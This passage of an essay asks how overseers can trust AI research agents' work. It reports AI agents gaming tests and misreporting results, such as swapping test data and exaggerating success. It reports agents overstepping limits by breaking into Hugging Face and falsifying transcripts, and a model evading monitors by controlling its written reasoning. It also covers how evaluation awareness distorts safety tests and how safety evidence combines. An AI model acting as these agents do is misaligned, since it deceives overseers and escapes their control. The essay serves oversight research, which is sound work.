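Peralice tried this with a task on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tends to cheat. Adding a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the model's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same sentence reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the numbers illustrate how large the error could be. Suppose a model cheats 34% of the time when it takes a task to be real and 7% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of a developer's tests, the developer will measure a rate of 0.90 × 7% + 0.10 × 34% = 9.7%, but the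 model will cheat 34% of the time in real work. More tests of the same kind won't correct the error, because the model will recognise most of those too.

Models are good at telling tests from real use when asked to. In UK AISI's testing for Anthropic, Opus 5 saw pairs of records, one from real use and one a synthetic imitation, and correctly identified which was which 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. Unprompted, Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in only 9.8% of runs, but it may have recognised tests in other runs without saying so.

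Astra mentioned the possibility more often, in 50.6% of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. The same reservation applies to the figure of 17 in 10,000.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI notes that a model may act carelessly because it mistakes its environment for a toy one. Astra often considered whether UK AISI's exercises were simulated, and if it attacks only when it correctly believes that they are, 12% overstates how often it would attack in real use. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies stated that parts of a real environment were simulated and then went beyond their authorised scope. An overseer therefore can't assume that test results always err in the same direction.

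### Records from real use

Records from real use largely avoid this problem because the agent is doing real work. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5 and found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. This figure excludes any attempts the monitoring missed, and it is a reliable guide to future behavior only if future work resembles past work. Such records are also unavailable until a company starts using the model.

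OpenAI tried to get similar information before release. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce that step with simulated tools. An automated monitor then checked the results for misbehaviour. Astra received 34 serious flags, for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and Sol received 73. Astra received minor flags on 13.62% of tasks, and Sol on 19.46%. OpenAI's examples of typical minor misbehaviour are overstating confidence and exaggerating success. These minor flags may matter more than the serious ones to someone who approves research, because she might approve an exaggerated result by mistake.

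Records can also help explain why agents misbehaved. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on the ExploitGym benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's early account was that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark. Two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer rather than stealing answer keys".

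Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They had already found a way to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for information about it. OpenAI had not implemented that check. About 700 agents joined the attack, even though they recognised it was outside the scope of their tasks.

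The remedy depends on the agents' goal. If the goal had been to get the answers, OpenAI could have prevented a repeat by guarding them better. Agents whose goal is to satisfy a scorer will keep trying even when the answers are secure, so a company also needs to screen out impossible tasks and give agents an acceptable way to report that they are stuck.

The finding is limited because the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and because the agents under investigation had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The evidence about motive also depends heavily on what those agents wrote while they worked.

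### The agent's written reasoning

Most current agents work through a problem in writing before they act or answer. This text, called a chain of thought, can help an overseer tell an honest failure from a deliberate one. OpenAI points out that if a model does poor work on safety research, its actions alone may not show whether it withheld effort or lacked the ability. Using the chain of thought as evidence assumes that the reasoning behind an action appears in the text, and that the model doesn't adjust the text for its readers.

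That assumption looked fairly safe in March 2026, when *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI had tested 13 models and found that they could not reliably control their written reasoning even when instructed to. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that monitors were less able to detect its misbehaviour. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast reports control scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

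Astra could underperform in tests undetected when OpenAI told it to, and it could sometimes evade monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI says these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to avoid detection. It also reports that it found no messages hidden in ordinary text and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI warns that if later models show similar declines, it would probably soon have much less confidence in its current monitoring.

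OpenAI hasn't established what caused the increase in control, but it says it is quite confident that the cause was not Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's use of this design alarmed safety experts, who mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

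The decline also casts some doubt on the comparison between 34 and 73 serious flags, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour there by examining the models' chains of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitor may miss more misbehaviour, which may explain part of the apparent improvement. The ExploitGym result is less doubtful because an attack is visible in the agent's actions.

### Measurements of the model's internals

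Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Anthropic did this with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates these numbers into short descriptions. In one case, Opus 5 was auditing expenses and found that two rules applied to the same receipt, so including both charges would count it twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both and mention the overlap. At the same point, the tool produced the description "the grader likely won't care", although the task had not mentioned a grader. The final report counted the receipt twice and did not mention the overlap.

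Such a measurement can reveal something that the written reasoning omits, but only if the translation is accurate. Even an accurate description doesn't prove by itself that the model acted for the reason it gives. Anthropic applied the tool mostly to transcripts that its monitors had already flagged, from an early version of Opus 5, so the results can't show how common this behaviour is in the finished model.

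Anthropic has since used internal measurements to study evaluation awareness. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Opus 5, the measurements linked the model's recognition of a test to a choice it made. Cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how this recognition changes the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because without knowing the direction and size of the change, nobody can use test results to estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

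### If someone checks the outputs anyway

When the check on an agent's outputs is complete, as a proof assistant's is, the agent's dispositions don't matter, because a sound recipe is sound even if a dishonest agent wrote it.

When a check is partial, as most are, the agent's dispositions determine which errors to expect and where. In the earlier example, the overseer's inspection caught 80% of a careless agent's flaws, and a result that passed had a 2.4% chance of being flawed. Suppose a persuasive agent produces flawed results just as often, but most of its flaws are of the kind reviewers overlook, so the same inspection catches only 30% of them. A result from this agent that passes has an 8% chance of being flawed, which is above the 4.8% limit for accepting a result when a flaw would lose 100 units. The overseer should therefore accept what passes from the careless agent and reject everything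 from the persuasive one. If she looked only at how often their work passes, she would prefer the persuasive agent, whose results pass 88% of the time, compared with 83% for the careless agent.

Knowing the agent's dispositions also helps an overseer decide where to look. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make some mistakes that people rarely make, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. A reviewer who looks only for the mistakes people usually make would probably not check the file names.

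Some dispositions cause harm that no check of the output can detect. The attack on Hugging Face would have been just as serious if every agent had also submitted a correct answer. And if an agent reports no flaws in a recipe, checking the report won't reveal a flaw that the agent could have found but didn't look for, so someone else has to search the recipe for it.

### How long the knowledge lasts

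An overseer's knowledge of one model may not hold for its successor, which can behave worse. UK AISI gives models an unfinished session in which they have already begun to compromise safety research, and measures how often they continue compromising it. Claude Mythos Preview continued 1.7% of the time, compared with 13.6% for its successor, Mythos 5, and 0.1% for the later Opus 5.

Evaluation awareness has been just as erratic. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. A month later, Opus 5 mentioned this less often than Sonnet 5, and Anthropic did not know why. Four days after Peralice published a post on how models often keep cheating when they are obviously in a test, Fable 5.2 became an exception.

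Sometimes a model becomes unavailable before anyone has finished studying it. According to Redwood Research, GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity in the Hugging Face incident. The main model was an internal one that the investigators could not query, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. As a result, nobody could test the explanation of the model's motive on the model itself.

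A company can rerun its old tests on each new model, but new models may recognise them. It can also limit what a new model may do until the model has a record of real use. OpenAI now requires new Astra models to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before it makes them widely available as coding agents inside the company. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, which would let overseers compare one model's failures with the next model's.

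Knowing which conditions lead to misbehaviour may stay useful for longer than any measured rate of misbehaviour. Impossible tasks led to cheating by Opus 4.7, false claims of completion by GPT-5.5, and the attack on Hugging Face, even though these cases involved different models from two companies. An overseer who gives a new agent a problem that may have no solution therefore has reason to check a reported success more closely, even before anyone has measured how often that agent cheats.

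## Knowing the methods used

When an agent reports success on a problem that may have no solution, the overseer needs to find out what methods the agent used. The write-up covers only the experiments the agent chose to report, and whether a result is sound often depends on what the agent did before choosing what to report.

### Several ways to reach the same number

Suppose an agent reports that a new training recipe raises a model's score on a benchmark of 1,000 questions from 70% to 72%. In the sound version of this experiment, the agent chose the recipe and the benchmark in advance, trained ten models with the old recipe and ten with the new one, and reported the two average scores. Models trained with the same recipe score differently because training is partly random. If the standard deviation of their scores is one percentage point, a two-point gap between averages of ten models would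 arise by chance less than once in 100,000 experiments.

An agent can also reach 72% with a recipe that improves nothing:

| What the agent did | Why the score is 72% |
|---|---|
| Tried forty variants, trained one model with each and discarded all but the best | The chance that at least one of the forty scores 72% or more by luck is about 60% |
| Let test questions into the training data | The model memorised one question in fifteen and answered 70% of the others correctly |
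| Changed the analysis after seeing the results | The agent dropped 28 questions that the model got wrong and did not rescore the old recipe, and 700 out of 972 is 72% |
| Chose the benchmark after seeing the results | The recipe gained two points on this benchmark and lost as much on others |

The headline and the charts could be identical in all five cases. Training another model with the winning recipe would probably expose a lucky run, but it wouldn't expose a leak, because the new model would memorise the same questions.

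None of this requires dishonesty. The agent may sincerely judge that the 28 questions were badly worded, and it may even be right. Its mistake was to look for bad wording only among the questions the model got wrong.

### What two AI scientist systems left out

An AI scientist system is a research agent that takes a project from first hypothesis to finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for flaws of this kind. They invented a puzzle in which a program must work out a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, so that the answers could not have been in the systems' training data.

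In one experiment, researchers secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its twenty runs and 97.48% in a fourth. It had replaced the test data with smaller samples or made-up examples, and it sometimes failed to mention this in its paper. Agent Laboratory also replaced the test data in two of its twenty runs and disclosed it in neither. One of those two runs scored 66% where 70% was possible, so the score would not have made a reader suspicious.

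Luo and colleagues also studied how the systems decide which experiment to develop or report. They gave each system five candidate experiments, then reversed the order of the test scores and left the training and validation scores alone. Researchers are supposed to choose between candidates using the validation scores and look at the test score only once, at the end, because a score used for choosing no longer gives a fair estimate of performance. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 never picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores, but it picked that candidate 49% of the time once it had the best test score. In Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

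The systems also chose benchmarks poorly. Each could choose four of twenty datasets. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest group when it could see the best previous score on each dataset, compared with 18.0% when it couldn't. A reader who sees only the four chosen datasets can't tell that the agent passed over sixteen others, or why.

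Neither system trained on the test data, but some newer systems have had access to test data through the internet. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) introduces a research agent of that name and compares it with others on predicting the effects of mutations in proteins. Kosmos had to be excluded from the comparison because it had retrieved the benchmark's answers from the web. An early run of DiscoveryAgent had also downloaded test data, despite instructions not to.

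### What access to the process adds

Luo and colleagues then measured how much a project's logs and code help in finding such flaws. For each of four flaws (poor choice of benchmark, leaked test data, misuse of metrics, and selection after seeing the results), they assembled 200 projects, half with the flaw and half without. An AI auditor judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

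| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flawed projects caught | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Suppose, as before, that 10% of an agent's results are flawed. A result that passes this audit has a 9.6% chance of being flawed, so the audit barely lowers the risk. With logs and code, the chance falls to 3.3%, which is below the 4.8% limit for accepting a result when a flaw would cause a loss of 100 units.

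These rates probably don't carry over to real oversight. The auditor was a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better. But its instructions also described the flaw to look for, which a real overseer doesn't know in advance, and the researchers had planted some of the flaws by hand and altered the logs to match.

Queen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with newer models. They took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's report on an astronomy project, altered 25 of them to make the results look better, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the altered ones. They scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if the auditor catches most of the errors and raises few false alarms. The auditor scored 0.965 with the agent's full record and 0.268 with the report alone, which means that even a newer model missed most of the errors without the record.

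The auditors did less well on the records of two other systems, even when those records contained the evidence. In one case, the altered report omitted a warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data. All three auditors missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

The researchers also gave people an hour to find errors planted in a paper from the protein project. Four reviewers had the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 errors each. Another four also had the agent's records and an AI assistant that could search them, and they averaged 3.5. With only eight participants, the size of the gap is very uncertain, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the records from that of the assistant. It does suggest that giving an overseer the code helps her little if she has only an hour.

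Both of DiscoveryAgent's audit experiments test whether a report matches the record. An auditor could score perfectly on them and still not notice that an accurately reported experiment was badly designed.

Automated audits also raise false alarms that somebody has to deal with. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) looks at 20 cases in which an auditing tool flagged general, non-scientific code that the study had classed as correct. In two cases, the code disagreed with the reference solution on the inputs the tool cited. In nine, it agreed on those inputs, and in the other nine, the tool gave no input that anyone could check.

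### Flaws that a reader can see

Some flaws in method are visible in the finished paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing for experiments. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

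The first question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learned in training. David Africa of UK AISI objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked its five main traits, which included "formal" and "cheerful". He also thought its main measure might be circular, because the agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait. The agent used few training texts and gave little reason for choosing them.

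The second question was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this inference "a huge leap". He added that the detection method the agent recommended instead was largely a copy of earlier work.

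Nearly all of this was visible in the output. A separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished PDFs made many of the same criticisms, including that failures with six hand-designed statistics don't prove nothing could work. An overseer who read either paper critically would have had enough reason to reject it. But the AI reviewer never accepted a draft, so nobody knows whether it can tell a bad paper from a good one.

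The paper's main text and appendix described different rules for raising an alarm. Without the code, Nguyen couldn't tell which rule had produced the results in one table.

The logs showed why the agents' papers were so weak. The first agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The second tried six approaches and abandoned them all within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left. An overseer could reject the paper without knowing this, but she needs it to decide what to do next. If she read only the paper, she might conclude that the line of research wasn't worth pursuing, but after reading the log, she would more likely send the agent back to test its first ideas properly.

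Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, so their two cases can't show how well a reader would detect that. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own approaches to the same questions. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same weaknesses, though GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 are both older than Astra and Opus 5. Together with the experiments on hidden flaws, the two cases suggest that a critical reader can often spot poor reasoning in a finished paper but is unlikely to spot an omission.

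### The agent's own summary

Asking the agent for a summary is the quickest way to learn what methods it used, but the overseer then depends on the agent she is supposed to be checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that human oversight is meaningful only if the person can "independently see into the loop". It criticizes developers for building agents that control how their work is presented, and it cites research on agents whose reports conceal failures.

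It also cites a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. This is unsafe because agents don't always follow their plans. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five.

A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. The two agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues sent their drafts to several automated reviewing tools. The most lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts, but the others were far more critical. Both agents cited the lenient verdict as important context in their final reports. An overseer who read only those reports would have given a real review too much weight.

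In the same experiment, each main agent delegated work to subagents, and in five cases a subagent invented or misrepresented a result. The main agents had been told to double-check the subagents' work, and they caught all five errors before the final draft. An overseer is in a similar position to a main agent, and she can catch such errors only if she has access to the work behind the report.

Reports can also misrepresent the work without any intent to deceive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, use the term "claim drift" for an unresolved mismatch between a claim and the sources, code or experiments it is based on. They built a research system to keep claims connected to this evidence, but their own audit still found drift rates of 3.6% to 16.7%. The three systems they compared it with did worse.

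A summary is still a useful guide to the record if each statement links to an entry that the overseer can open. The agent should not be able to edit those entries, because a log that it can rewrite is no more reliable than its own report. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified parts of some transcripts.

### More than anyone can read

Full logs are far too long for a person to read. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens in a single project on the equations of fluid flow. That is on the order of 100 billion words, which would take one person more than 3,000 working years to read at 250 words a minute.

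Even the results can be too much for overseers to review in full. Gusev and Bernal Neira had groups of coding agents work for a few weeks on problems in optimisation and physical science, and they estimate that fully reviewing the notes, drafts, proofs and code would take them months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

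An overseer can't feasibly read everything, but she can learn a lot from a small part of a record. One way is to check a random sample of runs. If a fault affects 5% of an agent's runs, checking 60 gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one example, however many runs there are in total. Sampling works well for finding habits, such as careless handling of data, but badly for finding a single decisive mistake. If one run in 10,000 used leaked data, her 60 checks would have a 0.6% chance of including it.

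For a mistake like that, she can work backwards from the claim. For the training recipe, she would ask which models produced the 72%, what data they trained on, and where the data came from. She can skip the thousands of entries unrelated to that number. An AI auditor found the leak in DiscoveryAgent's early run in roughly this way. It noticed that the agent was using stored predictions, traced them to a download of test data, and identified the research round when the download happened.

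If an agent tries 40 variants, discards 39 and reports a number from the one it kept, an overseer won't find the discarded variants by working backwards from that number, because it doesn't depend on them. She needs a complete list of runs. That list can be short even when the logs are enormous, since 40 variants take up only 40 lines.

An overseer will usually need an AI assistant to do the searching, and the assistant can be wrong. In the study by Queen and colleagues, one participant disputed an assistant's report of an error by pointing to a figure in the paper, and the assistant withdrew the claim. The participant could correct the assistant only because they also had access to the evidence.

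### What a usable record contains

*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes a test for such records. Independent auditors should be able to recover the evidence for each reported claim, the step that introduced the claim, and the evaluation that led the system to accept or reject it. For the training recipe, a record that passes this test and also covers the omissions described above would contain:

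- the original plan, with the benchmark, the measure of success and the rule for when to stop
- every run, including failed and abandoned ones, with its score
- each important decision, the alternatives that the agent considered, and the results it had already seen when it decided
- each departure from the plan or from the overseer's instructions, such as dropping 28 questions
- every dataset that the agent used or downloaded
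- for each number in the write-up, a link to the exact version of the code and data that produced it, so that somebody else can run it again

An entry's timing affects how useful it is as evidence. The same paper recommends that records distinguish what the system logged during the run from what someone reconstructed afterwards. If the agent explains its choice of benchmark before it has any scores, the scores can't have influenced the choice. An explanation it writes at the end may be a rationalisation, and even one it writes when making the choice may not give the real reason.

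A good record also lets an overseer return to a point before something went wrong. DiscoveryAgent saves the state of its code and findings as it works. When Queen and colleagues discovered the leak, they went back to the last state before the download, blocked the agent's access to the data, and let it continue from there. Without saved states, they would have had to accept a contaminated result or start again.

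An agent's methods can be flawed even when its record of them is complete. According to the proposal for claim-aware records, an agent can accurately log its use of a biased benchmark. The overseer can see which benchmark it used, but she still has to recognise the bias.

How much of the record an overseer should examine depends on the decision. To approve another small experiment, she might look only at the list of runs and the departures from the plan. Before a company uses a training recipe on a flagship model, someone should trace every number that the decision depends on. In both cases, the company has to require the full record before the work starts, because a small experiment may later become the basis for a large decision, and nobody can recover runs that an agent didn't log.

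## Knowing the state of the evidence

With a complete record, an overseer can check whether a result is sound. But large decisions usually depend on many results, and she can know that each is sound without knowing what they show together.

Suppose a company wants to use a new model as its next research agent. Its current agents have produced ten studies of whether the new model is safe, all with favourable results. The overseer traces every number and finds no mistakes, but she can't tell how strong the case for safety is by checking the studies one at a time. The case is very strong if the studies approach the question in ten unrelated ways, but if all ten depend on one doubtful assumption, it is hardly stronger than that assumption.

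### How sound studies can lead to a wrong conclusion

The combined judgement she needs is what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate, based on all the available research, of how likely a model is to be safe. It can be a risk report, a structured argument or one person's opinion. They call a model safe if it isn't scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate should be calibrated, so that about 1% of the models given a 1% chance of scheming turn out to scheme.

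They examine a plan in which each generation of agents does alignment research (research on how to make AI systems act as their developers intend) for the next. The company uses the resulting assessment to decide whether to deploy the new generation, and people do a smaller share of the research each time. Their argument assumes that the first agents aren't scheming, so an overseer can't dismiss it by pointing out that hers are honest.

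The argument starts by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task doesn't, but people may still judge the results well. Most people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, for example, even if they can't write down the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues worry about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which are fuzzy tasks that people judge badly in systematic ways.

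Safety assessments depend heavily on two such tasks. One is deciding what a measurement means. A company can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so researchers measure proxies, such as scores on honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models. Someone has to judge how much these reveal about the powerful model. The other task is combining pieces of evidence whose errors are related.

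Assessments can go wrong at two levels. In an output-level failure, a study reaches a wrong conclusion and its reviewers don't notice, partly because the agent learned from the same flawed judgement they apply. In an aggregation-level failure, every study is correct within its stated uncertainty, but whoever combines them treats related uncertainties as independent.

Research by people has both problems. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors may be harder to find in research by agents:

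- training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers tend to miss
- agents make some mistakes that people rarely make
- agents share weights, training data and training methods, so they tend to make the same errors
- agents produce so much research that an assessment may cite far more studies, with more complicated connections between them
- the alignment of very advanced systems may depend on arguments that people can't follow

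The support for these reasons is uneven, because developers have documented plenty of work that looks better than it is, but the fifth reason is a forecast. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, and they don't measure how often reviewers miss errors in agents' alignment research compared with people's. Gusev and Bernal Neira report some contrary experience. In the large body of research their agents produced, agents found and corrected every known error before any person had looked at the work. However, most of that research was mathematical, so its tasks were closer to crisp, and nobody knows how many errors the agents missed.

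The case for aggregation-level failures needs less evidence about agents because it follows from the arithmetic of combining studies.

### Ten studies and one assumption

Suppose each of the ten studies has a 90% chance of a favourable result if the new model is safe, and a 30% chance if it isn't. A favourable result is then three times as likely from a safe model, so each one triples the odds that the model is safe. If the studies are independent, ten favourable results multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. An overseer who started with even odds would put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 1 in 59,000.

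Now suppose all ten studies rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. Bowkis and colleagues suggest the persona selection model as a possible example. It is a theory of why AI assistants might behave like humans. If the assumption is false, each study has a 90% chance of a favourable result whether or not the AI model is safe.

The chance of ten favourable results from a safe model is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, as before. For an unsafe model it is

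0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5%.

Ten favourable results are therefore only about ten times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If safe and unsafe were equally likely before the results, the chance that the model is unsafe is now 1 in 11. Almost all of the 3.5% comes from the second term, which covers the case where the assumption is false and the studies can't distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

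| Favourable studies | Odds of safety multiplied by, if independent | Odds of safety multiplied by, if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 27 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 243 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 10.0 |

However many studies the agents add, studies that share an assumption can multiply the odds by at most one divided by the chance that the assumption is false. Here that chance is 10%, so the maximum is ten. In the earlier example, where accepting a flaw meant a loss of 1,000 units, the overseer could tolerate a risk of about 0.5%. Starting from even odds, five independent studies would bring the risk below 0.5%, but no number of studies that share this assumption would.

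She could get much stronger evidence by using the same effort differently. If research on the assumption reduced the chance that it was false from 10% to 1%, the ten studies would multiply the odds by about 100. If instead five of the studies rested on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption independently had a 10% chance of being false, the ten studies would multiply the odds by about 93.

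The example is pessimistic in one respect, because in it a false assumption biases every study towards finding safety. If a false assumption instead made each study a coin toss, ten favourable results would be very unlikely unless the assumption were true, and they would multiply the odds by about 3,000. The overseer therefore needs to know which way a false assumption would bias the results. If agents learn to produce work that pleases reviewers, and reviewers hope for good news, the overseer should expect a bias towards finding safety.

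The same ceiling applies to other arguments that a disaster is unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. They consider one in a thousand an optimistic estimate of the chance of a flaw. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers never need a retraction.

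Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, model and calculations. The same division can help an overseer find what studies share. Ten safety studies might share a theory of how AI systems form goals, a modelling choice (such as using a small system to stand in for a large one) and the code that scores the answers. If a separate team repeats all ten with new code, it may expose a mistake in the scoring, but it will still rely on the shared theory, even if that theory is wrong.

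A second, independent argument strengthens the case for a conclusion, which then loses its support only if both arguments are flawed. Safety engineers use such "multilegged" arguments for critical software. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, compare them to a system with two different versions of a program, which one might expect to be more reliable than either version alone. A second version adds little if it fails in the same situations as the first, and a second argument probably adds little if it shares the first one's flaws.

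### When every claim has to be true

The ten studies all support one conclusion, so a single convincing study might be enough. In many safety arguments, however, the conclusion follows only if several claims are all true. For example, a company might argue that a model is safe to release because the model lacks a dangerous skill, safeguards block attempts to misuse it, and staff would notice if the safeguards failed.

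Suppose such an argument needs ten claims to all be true, and each has a 95% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. If they are either all true or all false, it is 95%. If no two of them can be false at once, it is 50%. A shared cause of error therefore makes this argument stronger, whereas it weakened the ten studies. The overseer has to know whether a case needs all of its parts or only some of them to tell whether dependence between the parts strengthens or weakens it.

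*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) studies part of an argument with this structure, about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, and treats its claims as independent. It conjectures that high confidence would be very hard to reach in the individual claims, especially those that require judging uncertain future outcomes, and harder still in a whole safety argument. It suggests that an argument with several different lines of support might allow more confidence.

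### Finding what the studies share

Bowkis and colleagues suggest looking for shared errors in the agents, the people who review them, and the methods and concepts common to the research process. Some connections are easy to spot, such as two papers that use the same technique to examine a model's internals, but others go unnoticed until something fails. For instance, if a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had ruled this out would fail at the same time.

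Comparing studies in pairs can miss connections that appear only across a whole group. If someone tosses two fair coins and also records whether they match, knowing one of these three facts doesn't help predict either of the others, but knowing any two is enough to work out the third. Research results can be related in similar ways.

An assessor could try to avoid the problem by asking an agent to pick the few most important papers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that she would then depend on the agent's judgement of which papers matter. They suggest instead having an agent design a small set of new studies to capture what the whole body of research has shown. A separate agent then tries to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its score measures how much the new studies preserved. This would give people much less to read. But if the original studies share a false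 assumption, the new ones could earn a high score by reproducing it.

Assessors can also draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each claim depends on the others. Drawing it makes them state these connections explicitly, so critics can challenge them. The diagram can't include a connection that nobody has noticed, so an overseer should allow some uncertainty for missing assumptions.

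### Labels for each claim

Gusev and Bernal Neira propose a simpler way to keep track of evidence. They point out that journals have no accepted way to publish a result that a machine has checked and agents have reviewed but no person has read. They want researchers to release such results as short records. Each record would include the claim, its assumptions, the search for earlier work, and links to the proof or to code that others can rerun. It would also include the claim's status, meaning how it has been checked.

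| Status | What it tells an overseer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked | A program has verified the proof or reproduced the computation | Whether the formal statement means what the claim says, and whether the checker works |
| Reviewed by agents | At least one other agent has looked for faults | Whether the reviewer has the same blind spots as the author |
| Audited by sampling | Experts have measured the error rate in a sample of similar claims | Whether this particular claim is one of the errors |
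| Reviewed by a person | Someone has taken responsibility for judging it | How closely that person read it |

These labels would be clearly better than stating that "AI was used", which doesn't show whether the work was checked. They would let an overseer focus on very important claims that only agents have reviewed. They would also stop a guess from gaining authority as later papers repeat it, provided each paper repeats the label too.

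However, each label describes only one claim. The ten safety studies could have the same labels whether they were independent or all rested on one assumption, even though the odds in those two cases differ by a factor of almost 6,000.

Gusev and Bernal Neira's own project shows how much a shared support can matter. Their agents computed lower bounds for 289 optimisation problems, and a separate program checked the certificate for each bound. The agents first reported certified bounds for 269 problems. A later audit, also by agents, found that the checker had accepted steps it should have rejected. When the agents rechecked the old records, only 188 bounds passed. The other 81 lost their certified status because of faults in one program. Nobody showed that any of the bounds was false, but the original certificates no longer gave an overseer good reason to believe those 81.

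The proposed records list each claim's assumptions. The overseer can ask for the reverse, a list of assumptions and tools with every result that depends on each one. That list would have shown 269 results depending on the faulty checker, so she would have known to examine it first. The list will still be incomplete, because agents can record only the assumptions they recognise.

### Whether later research will correct the errors

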